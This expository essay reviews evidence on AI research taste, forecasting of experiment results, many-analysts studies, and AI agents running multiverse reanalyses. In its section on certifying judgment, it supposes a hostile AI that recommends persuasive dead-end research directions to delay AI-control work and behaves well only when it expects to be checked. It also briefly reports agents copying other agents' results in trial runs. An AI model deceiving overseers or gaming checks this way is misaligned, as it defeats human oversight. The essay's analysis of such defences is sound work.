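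Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Ratings of the AI's ideas fell further than ratings of the human ideas. The AI's advantage disappeared, as *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) summarizes it. These studies used AI from 2024, so they are poor evidence about current systems. They are still good evidence against relying on ratings of proposals, because an idea can sound new and fail for a reason that appears only when somebody tries it.

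Ratings from another AI cost less than ratings from experts, but they are probably worse. Kanke cites studies in which AI judges agreed with experts' preferences only some of the time, or little more often than chance. Kanke also cites a study in which AI judges leaned strongly towards saying yes when asked whether a proposal was sound.

Researchers may reveal their taste better through the work they choose than through the ratings they give. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that human communities went on to do. The AI agents fell well short of the human level, and collecting up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The agents were better at finding the general directions people pursued than at turning them into the concrete approaches people used. Two of the six models were too old to have been trained on the human papers, yet they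 matched more human ideas than the newer models did, so training on those papers probably didn't inflate the scores.

In this comparison, a proposal counts as a miss if nobody pursued it, however good it was, so an AI would get no credit for finding a neglected direction better than anything people had chosen. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that used citation velocity, the speed at which a paper gathers citations, as a sign of good taste. This measure has a similar weakness, because a paper in a crowded field has more potential citers.

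### Predicting a result

Experimental results are less a matter of opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model with extra training and a tool for finding papers can predict which of two ideas for reaching the same goal will score better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two methods of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, for example. On pairs of NLP ideas, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have read. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same task, so that people could use them to shortlist ideas before testing any.

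*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set the harder task of predicting the score itself. For each of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, it showed each model the earlier experiments in the same project, with their scores. It measured errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the previous score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation between identical runs made an average error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models had closed half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

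Predicting results well helps a team avoid experiments that will fail, but it is only part of choosing a direction. A team may correctly predict that an experiment will succeed and still have no reason to run it if everyone else expects the same result.

### When AI proposes the experiments

Kanke tested both how well AI models predict the results of experiments and how well they choose which ones to pursue. He gave six leading models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, so recent that there was hardly any follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model proposed five cheap experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team. It also set a numerical threshold for each experiment, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI agents then tried to run every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the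 results.

The AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Two-thirds of the completed experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to make similar choices. For one paper, all four larger models, both alone and in teams, started with the same check of the same argument.

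The models were better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing among them. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better guide than the experiment the model had written first. As far as he could measure, the models' forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had seen only the paper and the proposals, without the code or a literature search.

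A missed threshold didn't always mean a failed idea. Four of the agents tested the hypothesis that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of these agents had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set its threshold at 8 points and missed. The less obvious experiments also missed their thresholds more often, although they were at least as likely to be sound, valuable and new. A funder who rewarded agents for passing their own thresholds would therefore encourage easy thresholds and obvious experiments.

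AI models made all the judgments of value in this study. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models that proposed the experiments, although they didn't know whose proposals they were judging. The study is therefore better evidence about how many distinct, workable experiments AI can produce than about whether any of them will matter to NLP.

### Beating the experts on a fixed problem

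AI's most impressive results come from tests where somebody else chooses the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results, and their main test covers the last two. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. A person or a model proposed experiments, and the same AI programmer carried them out, so the proposer's coding skill made no difference. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

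They then compared how much computing each contestant needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

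This is strong evidence that AI can make good decisions within a well-defined project. The tasks made that easier by giving a quick and reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop, but real research is usually more like the version with hidden scoring.

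The models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. The tasks are a poor test of whether AI can invent, because people can do them well with known methods.

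Choosing the problem is the part of research that AI companies have been slowest to delegate to AI. Earlier in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how four leading AI companies were using agents internally. According to Kanke, METR saw no sign that agents were choosing the research agenda or controlling the budget at any of them.

### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) added much longer tasks to the test and concluded that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

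METR also gave models some tasks that no program could score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The scores for test design were based on the opinions of METR's staff. They were well placed to judge because they design such tests for a living, but a different group might have wanted different tests. Their ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5, which is presumably lower than what METR would need to adopt a design. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

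Other evidence also suggests that AI is weaker where success is hard to check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks" but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

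One likely reason is that companies can automatically reward a model in training, millions of times over, for programs that run and proofs that a checker accepts, but have no comparable reward for choosing a good research direction. The lack of a specification for a good direction makes judgment harder to teach as well as to certify.

### Can AI ask good mathematical questions?

Mathematics has the best automatic checks of any field, so AI's success at proving theorems may give a misleading picture of its other mathematical abilities. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that mathematicians create new concepts in at least four ways:

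- They turn an existing practice into an object of study, as Alan Turing did in 1936 when he formalized what a clerk does in following a rulebook.
- They borrow a structure from science. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell apart abstract systems that change over time.
- They invent a concept to solve a stubborn problem. Évariste Galois explained which equations have solutions in terms of roots by studying the symmetries of their solutions, and this work led to group theory.
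- They connect distant fields, either by noticing a link between quantities that people can already compute or by building new machinery where no link exists.

Gangloff also distinguishes two ways of arriving at a conjecture. Some people generalize from many worked examples, as with the Collatz conjecture. Others choose a claim because it would imply a result they want. Gerhard Frey proposed that any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a curve with impossible properties, which gave mathematicians a reason to prove a claim about such curves. Before Frey built this curve, a program would have had no list of candidates to search.

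He argues that current AI systems recombine moves they have already learned. They can therefore search very well for an example, a counterexample or a proof, but can't invent a new kind of object to search for, however long they run. He thinks skill at one kind of creativity probably doesn't transfer to the others, so he wants benchmarks to report a separate score for each.

Separate scores are a good idea whether or not Gangloff is right about the limits of AI, which he calls a bet that could lose. He wrote in August, and by November Claude had suggested the chain of theta lifts behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That chain at least looks like new machinery connecting distant fields. Gangloff could reply that theta lifts already existed and that Claude only combined them in a new way. His test of a real concept is whether it turns out to be short and later results reuse it, and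 it is too early to apply that test to Claude's idea.

Much of the evidence on the questions AI poses comes from the impressions of individual mathematicians. In July, Buzzard said of machines asked to pose questions, "they're abysmal" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). He found their questions boring, obviously true or obviously false. In the same interview, he said that AI couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof. Four months later Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so his opinion of AI's questions may go out of date just as quickly.

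In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker expects AI to become as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon". He also says that solving hard problems is only a small part of what mathematicians do, and that they find good definitions and build theories. His forecast may be right, but he doesn't give an example of an AI inventing a definition that mathematicians went on to use.

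### Good judgment without a certificate

People who object to taking research advice from AI often conflate the claim that AI has poor judgment with the claim that nobody can certify its judgment even when it is good. The first claim is getting weaker, since Opus 5.5 already designs some experiments better than experts do, and METR's staff think more highly of AI's test designs than they did a year ago. But this progress doesn't give people a way to certify a particular recommendation.

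Suppose two AIs have equally superb research taste, but one wants to help its users and the other wants to delay work on controlling AI. Their aims wouldn't matter if they were submitting proofs to the kernel, but here each recommends a research direction and gives persuasive reasons. The hostile AI can use its taste to find a direction that looks excellent but leads nowhere useful, so better judgment lets it do more harm.

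A long record of scored predictions could be a partial substitute. If people check 300 randomly chosen recommendations from an AI and all of them turn out well, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its recommendations of that kind are bad, because an AI with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). People could build such a record quickly for small experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 spend longer thinking between experiments, it commonly wrote numerical predictions without being told to, and each could be scored within hours.

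Whole research directions take much longer to judge. People would need to follow about 200 of them to distinguish an AI whose directions succeed 60% of the time from one whose directions succeed 50%. A laboratory that pursued 20 at once and needed two years to judge each would take 20 years. Companies replace their models every few months, so by then nobody would be using the model that was tested.

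A hostile AI could also behave well only when it expected a check. It could give excellent advice on 300 small questions and bad advice on the one that mattered, if it could tell them apart. Kanke's design suggests a partial defence. His agents committed to their rankings before any experiment ran, and even the experiments they ranked last were run. If people always funded a few randomly chosen low-ranked directions, an AI would risk exposure whenever it ranked a good one low. It could still leave the best direction off the list, and people could not detect the omission by scoring its rankings.

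People would also have to decide what to score. A suitable scoring rule rewards an AI for reporting its honest probabilities, but only for events that somebody has defined. If an AI had an excellent record of predicting which training methods reduce a model's errors, people would have good reason to trust its next such prediction, but much less reason to trust its view that reducing those errors was the best use of the next five years.

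## Why do experts with the same data disagree?

After researchers have chosen a problem and collected their data, they still have to decide which records to drop, how to measure each concept, which other variables to take into account and which statistical model to use. These decisions require judgment, which a proof checker cannot certify. A decision with two or more defensible options is called a fork. Ten forks with two options each lead to 1,024 different analyses (2¹⁰) of the same data.

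To find out how much analysts' choices affect the answer, researchers use a many-analysts design, in which many teams independently analyze the same data to answer the same question. Since the data are identical, any difference between the answers comes from what the analysts did.

### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

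The teams' median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. A ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone makes no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. If a player with the lightest skin has a 0.43% chance of a red card in each game, which is the average for all players, these estimates imply a chance of between 0.38% and 1.25% for a player with the darkest skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of control variables.

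Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found similar disagreement about brain scans. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3%, depending on the question. Nearly all the teams agreed on some questions, but on five of the nine, 22% to 37% said yes and the rest said no.

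*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) describes a finance study in which Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. The teams agreed less on the more difficult tasks. Menkveld's group called the spread of estimates across analysts using the same sample the nonstandard error. A standard error doesn't include this spread, because it measures how much an estimate would vary if one analyst repeated the same analysis on new samples. Most papers report only the standard error, so they understate the uncertainty.

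Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out why researchers with the same data reach different results. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

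The organizers recorded each team's work in detail and identified 107 features, such as the choice of statistical model, that at least three teams shared. These features and the teams' expertise and prior beliefs left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. But the organizers had results from only 71 teams, so they could test only a few combinations of decisions at a time.

### Tiny effects, opposite conclusions

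The 95.2% is less alarming than it sounds because the estimates varied little. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. A common benchmark for a "small" effect is 0.2. After they removed the variation expected from statistical error, that range shrank to within 0.014 of zero. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, so two teams can get almost the same number and report opposite results.

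In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agree, and say they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects. They add that the teams relied heavily on statistical significance. The share of a team's results that were significant explained 25% of the variation in conclusions, far more than anything else.

Mathur's group is right about the estimates, but the disagreement about conclusions still matters. A minister who read only the conclusions would have received conflicting advice about an effect that nearly every team measured as close to zero. To avoid this, the teams would have needed to agree on how large an effect must be to count as support for the hypothesis, and a calculation can't settle that.

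### One hundred published claims

Organizers of these studies may have picked questions especially likely to divide analysts. The studies' results are also hard to compare. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found eight many-analysts studies in the social sciences, but only three gave comparable effect sizes for every analyst.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) randomly sampled 100 studies from across fields, published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the original data. In total, 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses. Each researcher first used the methods they thought best and judged whether the data supported the claim. They then produced a single estimate to compare with the original, sometimes following instructions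 on, for example, which participants to exclude.

Aczel and colleagues converted the estimates, where they could, to Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. The heights of the footballers in the red-card study have a standard deviation of 6.7 cm, so a *d* of 0.05 would be a height difference of about 3 mm and a *d* of 0.20 about 1.3 cm.

| Comparison with the original study | Result |
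|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 |
| Reanalyses reaching the same conclusion | 74% of 504 |
| Reanalyses finding no effect or an unclear result | 24% of 504 |
| Reanalyses finding the opposite effect | 2% of 504 |
| Claims upheld by more than half of their reanalysts | 80 of 100 |
| Claims upheld by every reanalyst | 34 of 100 |

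The direction of a published effect was therefore much more reliable than its size. The last figure depends on how many people reanalyse each claim. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). The real figure was higher, which suggests that some claims are solid and most of the disagreement is about the others. With ten reanalysts per claim instead of five, fewer than 34 claims would probably have had unanimous agreement.

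The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original authors favoured choices that made their effects look large, the reanalysts favoured cautious ones, or both.

Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Reanalysts unanimously agreed with nearly half of the experimental claims, but with less than a third of the observational ones. An experimenter controls more of the conditions and usually has fewer variables to choose from. Large samples didn't help, presumably because more data can reduce the standard error without making it clearer which analysis to choose.

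The study's limits could make disagreement look more or less common than it is. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't obtain and studies whose results other researchers had tried and failed to reproduce, so the remaining studies may be more robust than average. The reanalysts chose which studies to work on and could read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods, although some may have wanted to find something new. Five people can't show the full range of defensible answers, and some of the disagreement may come from weak analysis by the original researchers or the reanalysts. The figures are good evidence that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure it precisely.

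### Would better analysts agree?

Differences in analysts' skill seem to explain little of the disagreement. Aczel and colleagues found that reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result, though most rated themselves highly, so the comparison included few beginners. Other researchers also reviewed the reanalyses, and their assessments gave no indication that poor statistical practice explained the spread. Silberzahn's and Breznau's groups likewise found that expertise explained little.

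Kummerfeld and Jones dispute this for the red-card study in *One data set, many analysts* (2023). They sorted the study's 29 teams by how much confidence the other analysts had in their work. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 among the teams with the top rating and 0.51 among those with the lowest ratings. Kummerfeld and Jones treat confidence as a rough measure of expertise. That is plausible, but analysts may also have trusted the teams whose approach matched their own. Such teams would agree whether or not they were right.

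Experience may matter more in some fields. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports on 38 teams that analysed brain measurements made with infrared light. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset. The evidence overall suggests that using better analysts would remove some of the most extreme answers, but that competent people would still disagree often.

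### What was the question?

Quantitative Social Research's *New Publication* summarizes advice from the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl on how to run many-analysts studies. They warn that different results don't always indicate a problem, so organizers should define the kind of uncertainty they want to measure. They had already made a similar complaint about the red-card study, which they thought had exaggerated the disagreement by asking a vague question. From the teams' reports, they identified at least four versions of it:

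1. Do dark-skinned players receive more red cards on average, for whatever reason?
2. Do referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly than light-skinned players who are otherwise alike?
3. Which factors best predict red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
4. What new or surprising patterns can an unusual method find?

An invented example shows how the answers to the first two questions can differ. Suppose referees ignore skin tone, and defenders receive a red card in 1% of games and forwards in 0.5%. If 60% of dark-skinned players are defenders, but 40% of light-skinned players are, then dark-skinned players receive red cards in 0.8% of games and light-skinned players in 0.7%. A team that answers the first question will report an odds ratio of about 1.14. A team that compares players in the same position will report exactly 1. Both teams are right, but they are estimating different quantities,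 or estimands.

Kummerfeld and Jones quote emails from real teams that divided in this way. One team assumed the question was whether players get more red cards solely because of their skin tone. Another used no control variables, even after reviewers objected, because it only wanted to describe the pattern. A club planning for suspensions could use the second team's answer, while a league investigating its referees would need the first team's.

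Auspurg and Brüderl then fixed the question to the second version, discrimination, and measured the spread again. They ran a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible combination of choices. They either omitted each of five kinds of control (age, height, weight, position, and club or country) or included it in one of two ways, and they either included or omitted the share of games won. This made 486 models (3⁵ × 2). The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Among the ten original teams that had clearly asked about discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10.

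The ten teams' results are better evidence, because the teams made their own choices and still reached similar results. The 486 models differ only in ways that Auspurg and Brüderl allowed. For example, they never controlled for goals scored, because a player who has been sent off can't score, so red cards affect goals. They were unsure whether to control for a player's club, so they ran the models with and without it, and including it lowered the average estimate by 0.12. These decisions are sensible, but they depend on beliefs about football as well as the data.

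Auspurg and Brüderl don't believe that the 486 models found discrimination, because the data didn't record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch or how often he fouled. The two researchers calculated that a missing factor would make the result statistically insignificant if it correlated at about 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards. They thought such factors probably existed, so all the models could be wrong even if they gave the same answer.

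In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) made a similar objection to Breznau's study. The study had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from jobs to housing, so the teams were testing many hypotheses. Much of the variation was also between models run by the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share of variation between teams at 11.2%, which they still considered important because each team's conclusion would normally become the main finding of a paper. They accepted that more precise questions might reduce the spread, but said nobody yet had the evidence to know by how much.

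### Fixing the question in advance

Huntington-Klein and Portner supplied some of that evidence by having 146 teams do the same task three times, with less freedom each time. DACA is an American immigration programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children stay and work. The teams estimated how much it changed the chance that the people it covered worked full-time. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with more weight on the more precise ones.

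| Round | What the organizers fixed | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates | Middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy, the outcome and the data source | 2.6 | 1.2 to 4.3 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| 2 | Also which people to compare | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 5.1 | 3.6 to 6.0 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

Prescribing the same comparison for every team in the second round widened the spread slightly, from 3.1 points to 4.0, mainly because only 20% to 25% of the teams followed the definition of the treated group exactly. Some counted people who had arrived at 16, when the rule said under 16. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get estimates like those in the third round, while the other teams' estimates stayed closer to those in the first. In the third round, when every team received the same cleaned data, the spread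 fell to 2.4 points.

This is weaker support for Auspurg and Brüderl than their own reanalysis, but the two are consistent. The DACA teams started with a much clearer question than the red-card teams, so the organizers had less vagueness to remove. The overall fall in variance was also not statistically significant, partly because a few extreme answers remained. Even in the third round, one team estimated that DACA had lowered the chance of full-time work by 81 percentage points.

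The same results show how large a nonstandard error can be. In the first round, the typical team reported a standard error of 0.7 points. If that team had repeated its analysis on fresh samples, the middle half of its estimates would have spanned about 0.9 points. The middle half of the different teams' estimates spanned 3.1 points. By the third round both spans were about 2.4 points, but much of the gap closed because the teams were using smaller samples, which increased their standard errors.

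Much of the remaining choice was about which variables to control for. Across the three rounds, the teams submitted 435 analyses with 333 different sets of controls. The choice of controls made little difference to the estimates here, but Huntington-Klein and Portner don't expect that to be true of other questions.

### Twenty-nine valid certificates

A proof checker could have certified the arithmetic of every team in the red-card study. Each certificate would show that a given data file, set of controls and statistical model produce a certain odds ratio. A certificate for 0.89 wouldn't contradict one for 2.93, because they would cover different calculations. Someone who wanted to defend or accuse the referees could choose a convenient analysis and attach a valid proof.

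An exact definition of the estimand would make the certificates more useful. In the second DACA round, software could have told most of the teams that their treated group broke the organizers' rules. But the organizers had to choose those rules, and their choice affected the answer. They narrowed the treated group's age range and specified a comparison group, and the median estimate eventually rose from 2.6 points to 5.1. Neither number is a mistake, and a government that wanted to extend the programme to older immigrants might have good reason to prefer an estimate that included more of them.

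Kummerfeld and Jones describe two biomedical papers that used the same data to compare how genes respond to inflammation in mice and in people. One concluded that mice "greatly mimic" human disease and the other that they "poorly mimic" it. One team had analysed only a subset of the variables that the other used. A checker could confirm both sets of calculations, but a company deciding whether to test a drug on mice would still need to know which genes matter for that drug.

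Reporting the results of many plausible models, known as a multiverse analysis, would make it harder to hide an inconvenient result, and software can run hundreds of models with little effort. People would still have to decide which models to include. For the red-card data, they would also have to judge whether differences in playing time or fouls could account for the result, because none of the 486 models included that information.

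## Do AI analysts settle the disagreement?

AI agents can now carry out a whole data analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report, for a few dollars. This could help with the disagreement among human analysts in two ways. Agents might all choose the best analysis or, if there isn't one, run all the defensible ones and show how much the answer depends on the choice. Gao and Xiao (2026) tried both approaches in *When AI Analysts Disagree*.

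### 150 agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents every trade and price quote over ten years for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models and tested six hypotheses, for example that trading volume had not changed. Each agent chose its own measures, estimated the average change per year and wrote a report. Gao and Xiao copied the design of Menkveld's study of 164 human teams, which took about 27 years of labour. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. They had to be isolated because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' results.

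The agents disagreed most about volume. Those that counted the dollars traded typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right when prices rise. If traders exchange 100 shares at $200 one year and 80 shares at $400 in a later year, the number of shares falls by a fifth while the dollar value rises from $20,000 to $32,000. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points. The standard errors did not reveal the problem, since every agent's volume estimate was statistically significant.

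On market efficiency, a seemingly minor technical choice reversed the answer. Many agents measured the correlation between one price change and the next, which should be close to zero in an efficient market. If this correlation moves from −0.2 to −0.1, it has risen, but its absolute size has fallen. Agents that used the absolute size typically found an increase of 1.6% a year, while agents that kept the sign found a decrease of 0.6%.

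Much of the disagreement was between models. On efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used this kind of correlation, while every agent running on Claude Opus used a different measure. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them counted shares, so the middle half of their volume estimates spanned only 1.7 points. Someone who had used only OpenAI's agents might have thought the question was settled. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right analysis, because they may all default to the same method whether or not it is right.

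### Review and imitation

Two AI reviewers then criticized each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Revised estimates moved away from the median slightly more often than towards it.

AI reviewers can still be useful. Counting dollars instead of shares is not a mistake, so a reviewer has nothing to correct, but AI reviewers do much better with real errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models caught the first set so easily that the researchers had to make subtler ones, partly by deleting important information. The test didn't measure how often the models raised false alarms. For comparison, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 human reviewers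 found an average of only 2.6 out of nine major errors.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI agents' and graduate students' reviews of 72 student data-analysis projects. The two groups found largely different problems. The agents were especially good at finding errors in how students carried out their analyses, but according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they missed problems of interpretation and context.

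In the last stage of the SPY experiment, Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. Among agents using the same kind of measure, the spread now fell by 80% to 99% on some questions. But the agents were mostly copying. On volume, 87% of those that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in one direction. (Formal debate between AI systems is a different procedure, which this experiment didn't test.)

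### Running every defensible analysis

Since the agents would not converge for good reasons, Gao and Xiao built a system that uses them to run a multiverse analysis of a published paper. No agent checks its own work:

1. One agent records the paper's main claim and the numbers to reproduce, and a person reviews this record. Another agent redoes the original analysis, and the process stops unless the numbers match.
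2. An agent lists the forks and all the plausible options at each, without judging them. The papers had between 138 and 266 options each.
3. A different agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must measure what the claim is about, suit the design of the study, and not duplicate another option. This agent also picks the four to eight most important forks and chooses the test of statistical significance, before any agent has produced an alternative estimate.
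4. Another agent writes and runs a program that tries the combinations of valid options at those forks, usually 100 to 250 of them.
5. A reviewing agent looks for faults in the program, and nobody reads the results until the serious ones have been dealt with.
6. Two more agents compare the results with what the paper says about its most important forks and write a report, in which a script must generate every number.

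The review in step 5 found five errors bad enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 lesser ones. One agent had applied the label "randomization test" to an invalid procedure that would have produced plausible numbers. The whole process typically cost $56 per paper.

### Reproduced but not supported

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a leading management journal, whose identities they keep confidential. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten. An analysis counted as supporting a paper's claim if the effect had the published direction and was statistically significant. The table gives the results for six papers.

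| Paper | Analyses with the published direction | Analyses supporting the claim | What the agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The paper's significance test was too generous |
| E | 22% | 0% | The estimate relies on comparisons with groups already affected by the change under study |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The result always holds with the authors' preferred type of model |
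| H | 77% | 0% | The answer depends on which significance test is right |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the supporting analyses also find an "effect" before anything had happened |

The agents reproduced Paper E's coefficients to within 0.0000005, but none of the 108 informative alternatives supported the paper's claim. The published calculation was a poor way to measure the claimed effect.

Paper C treated its observations as more independent than they were, which is a common problem. Suppose a new law applies to whole regions, and a study follows 1,000 firms in ten of them. Firms in the same region share the same law and local economy, so the study has closer to ten independent observations of the law's effect than 1,000. In Paper C, the chance of seeing so strong a result without any real effect was less than 0.1% under the original test, but 15% under a test that accounted for the regions.

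The share of supporting analyses can also mislead. Paper J's share was 47%, but 90 of its 91 supporting analyses failed a basic check. Paper B, which is not in the table, had a share of only 9%, but a second method in the paper gave much stronger evidence for its claim.

The system was most clearly useful when a paper made a claim that a program could test. Five of the ten papers contained a reassuring statement that their own data contradicted. One reported that its results were similar without one group of observations, but when the agents left that group out, the effect fell to about zero. Referees rarely have time to check such statements.

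A much larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used AI agents to run 62,409 analyses of claims from 324 finance papers. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. They had found the original data or code for 20 papers and had to rebuild most of the data from databases that had since changed. On average, 68% of the analyses of a claim found an effect in the same direction, but only 25% supported the claim, even with a looser test of significance. Average support was 41% for claims whose main estimate the agents had reproduced and 14% for the rest, so reproduction is some evidence for a claim, though far from proof. Some of the low support may be due to substitute data rather than weak claims. Gao and Xiao also warn against expecting a good study to pass every test, because authors might then report only the tests it passes.

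### A second opinion on the forks

These percentages depend on the agent that rates the options in step 3. To find out how much, Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat the whole process on the ten management papers. It reached the same overall verdict on six of them. The two systems agreed on 74% of options about statistical technique but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include.

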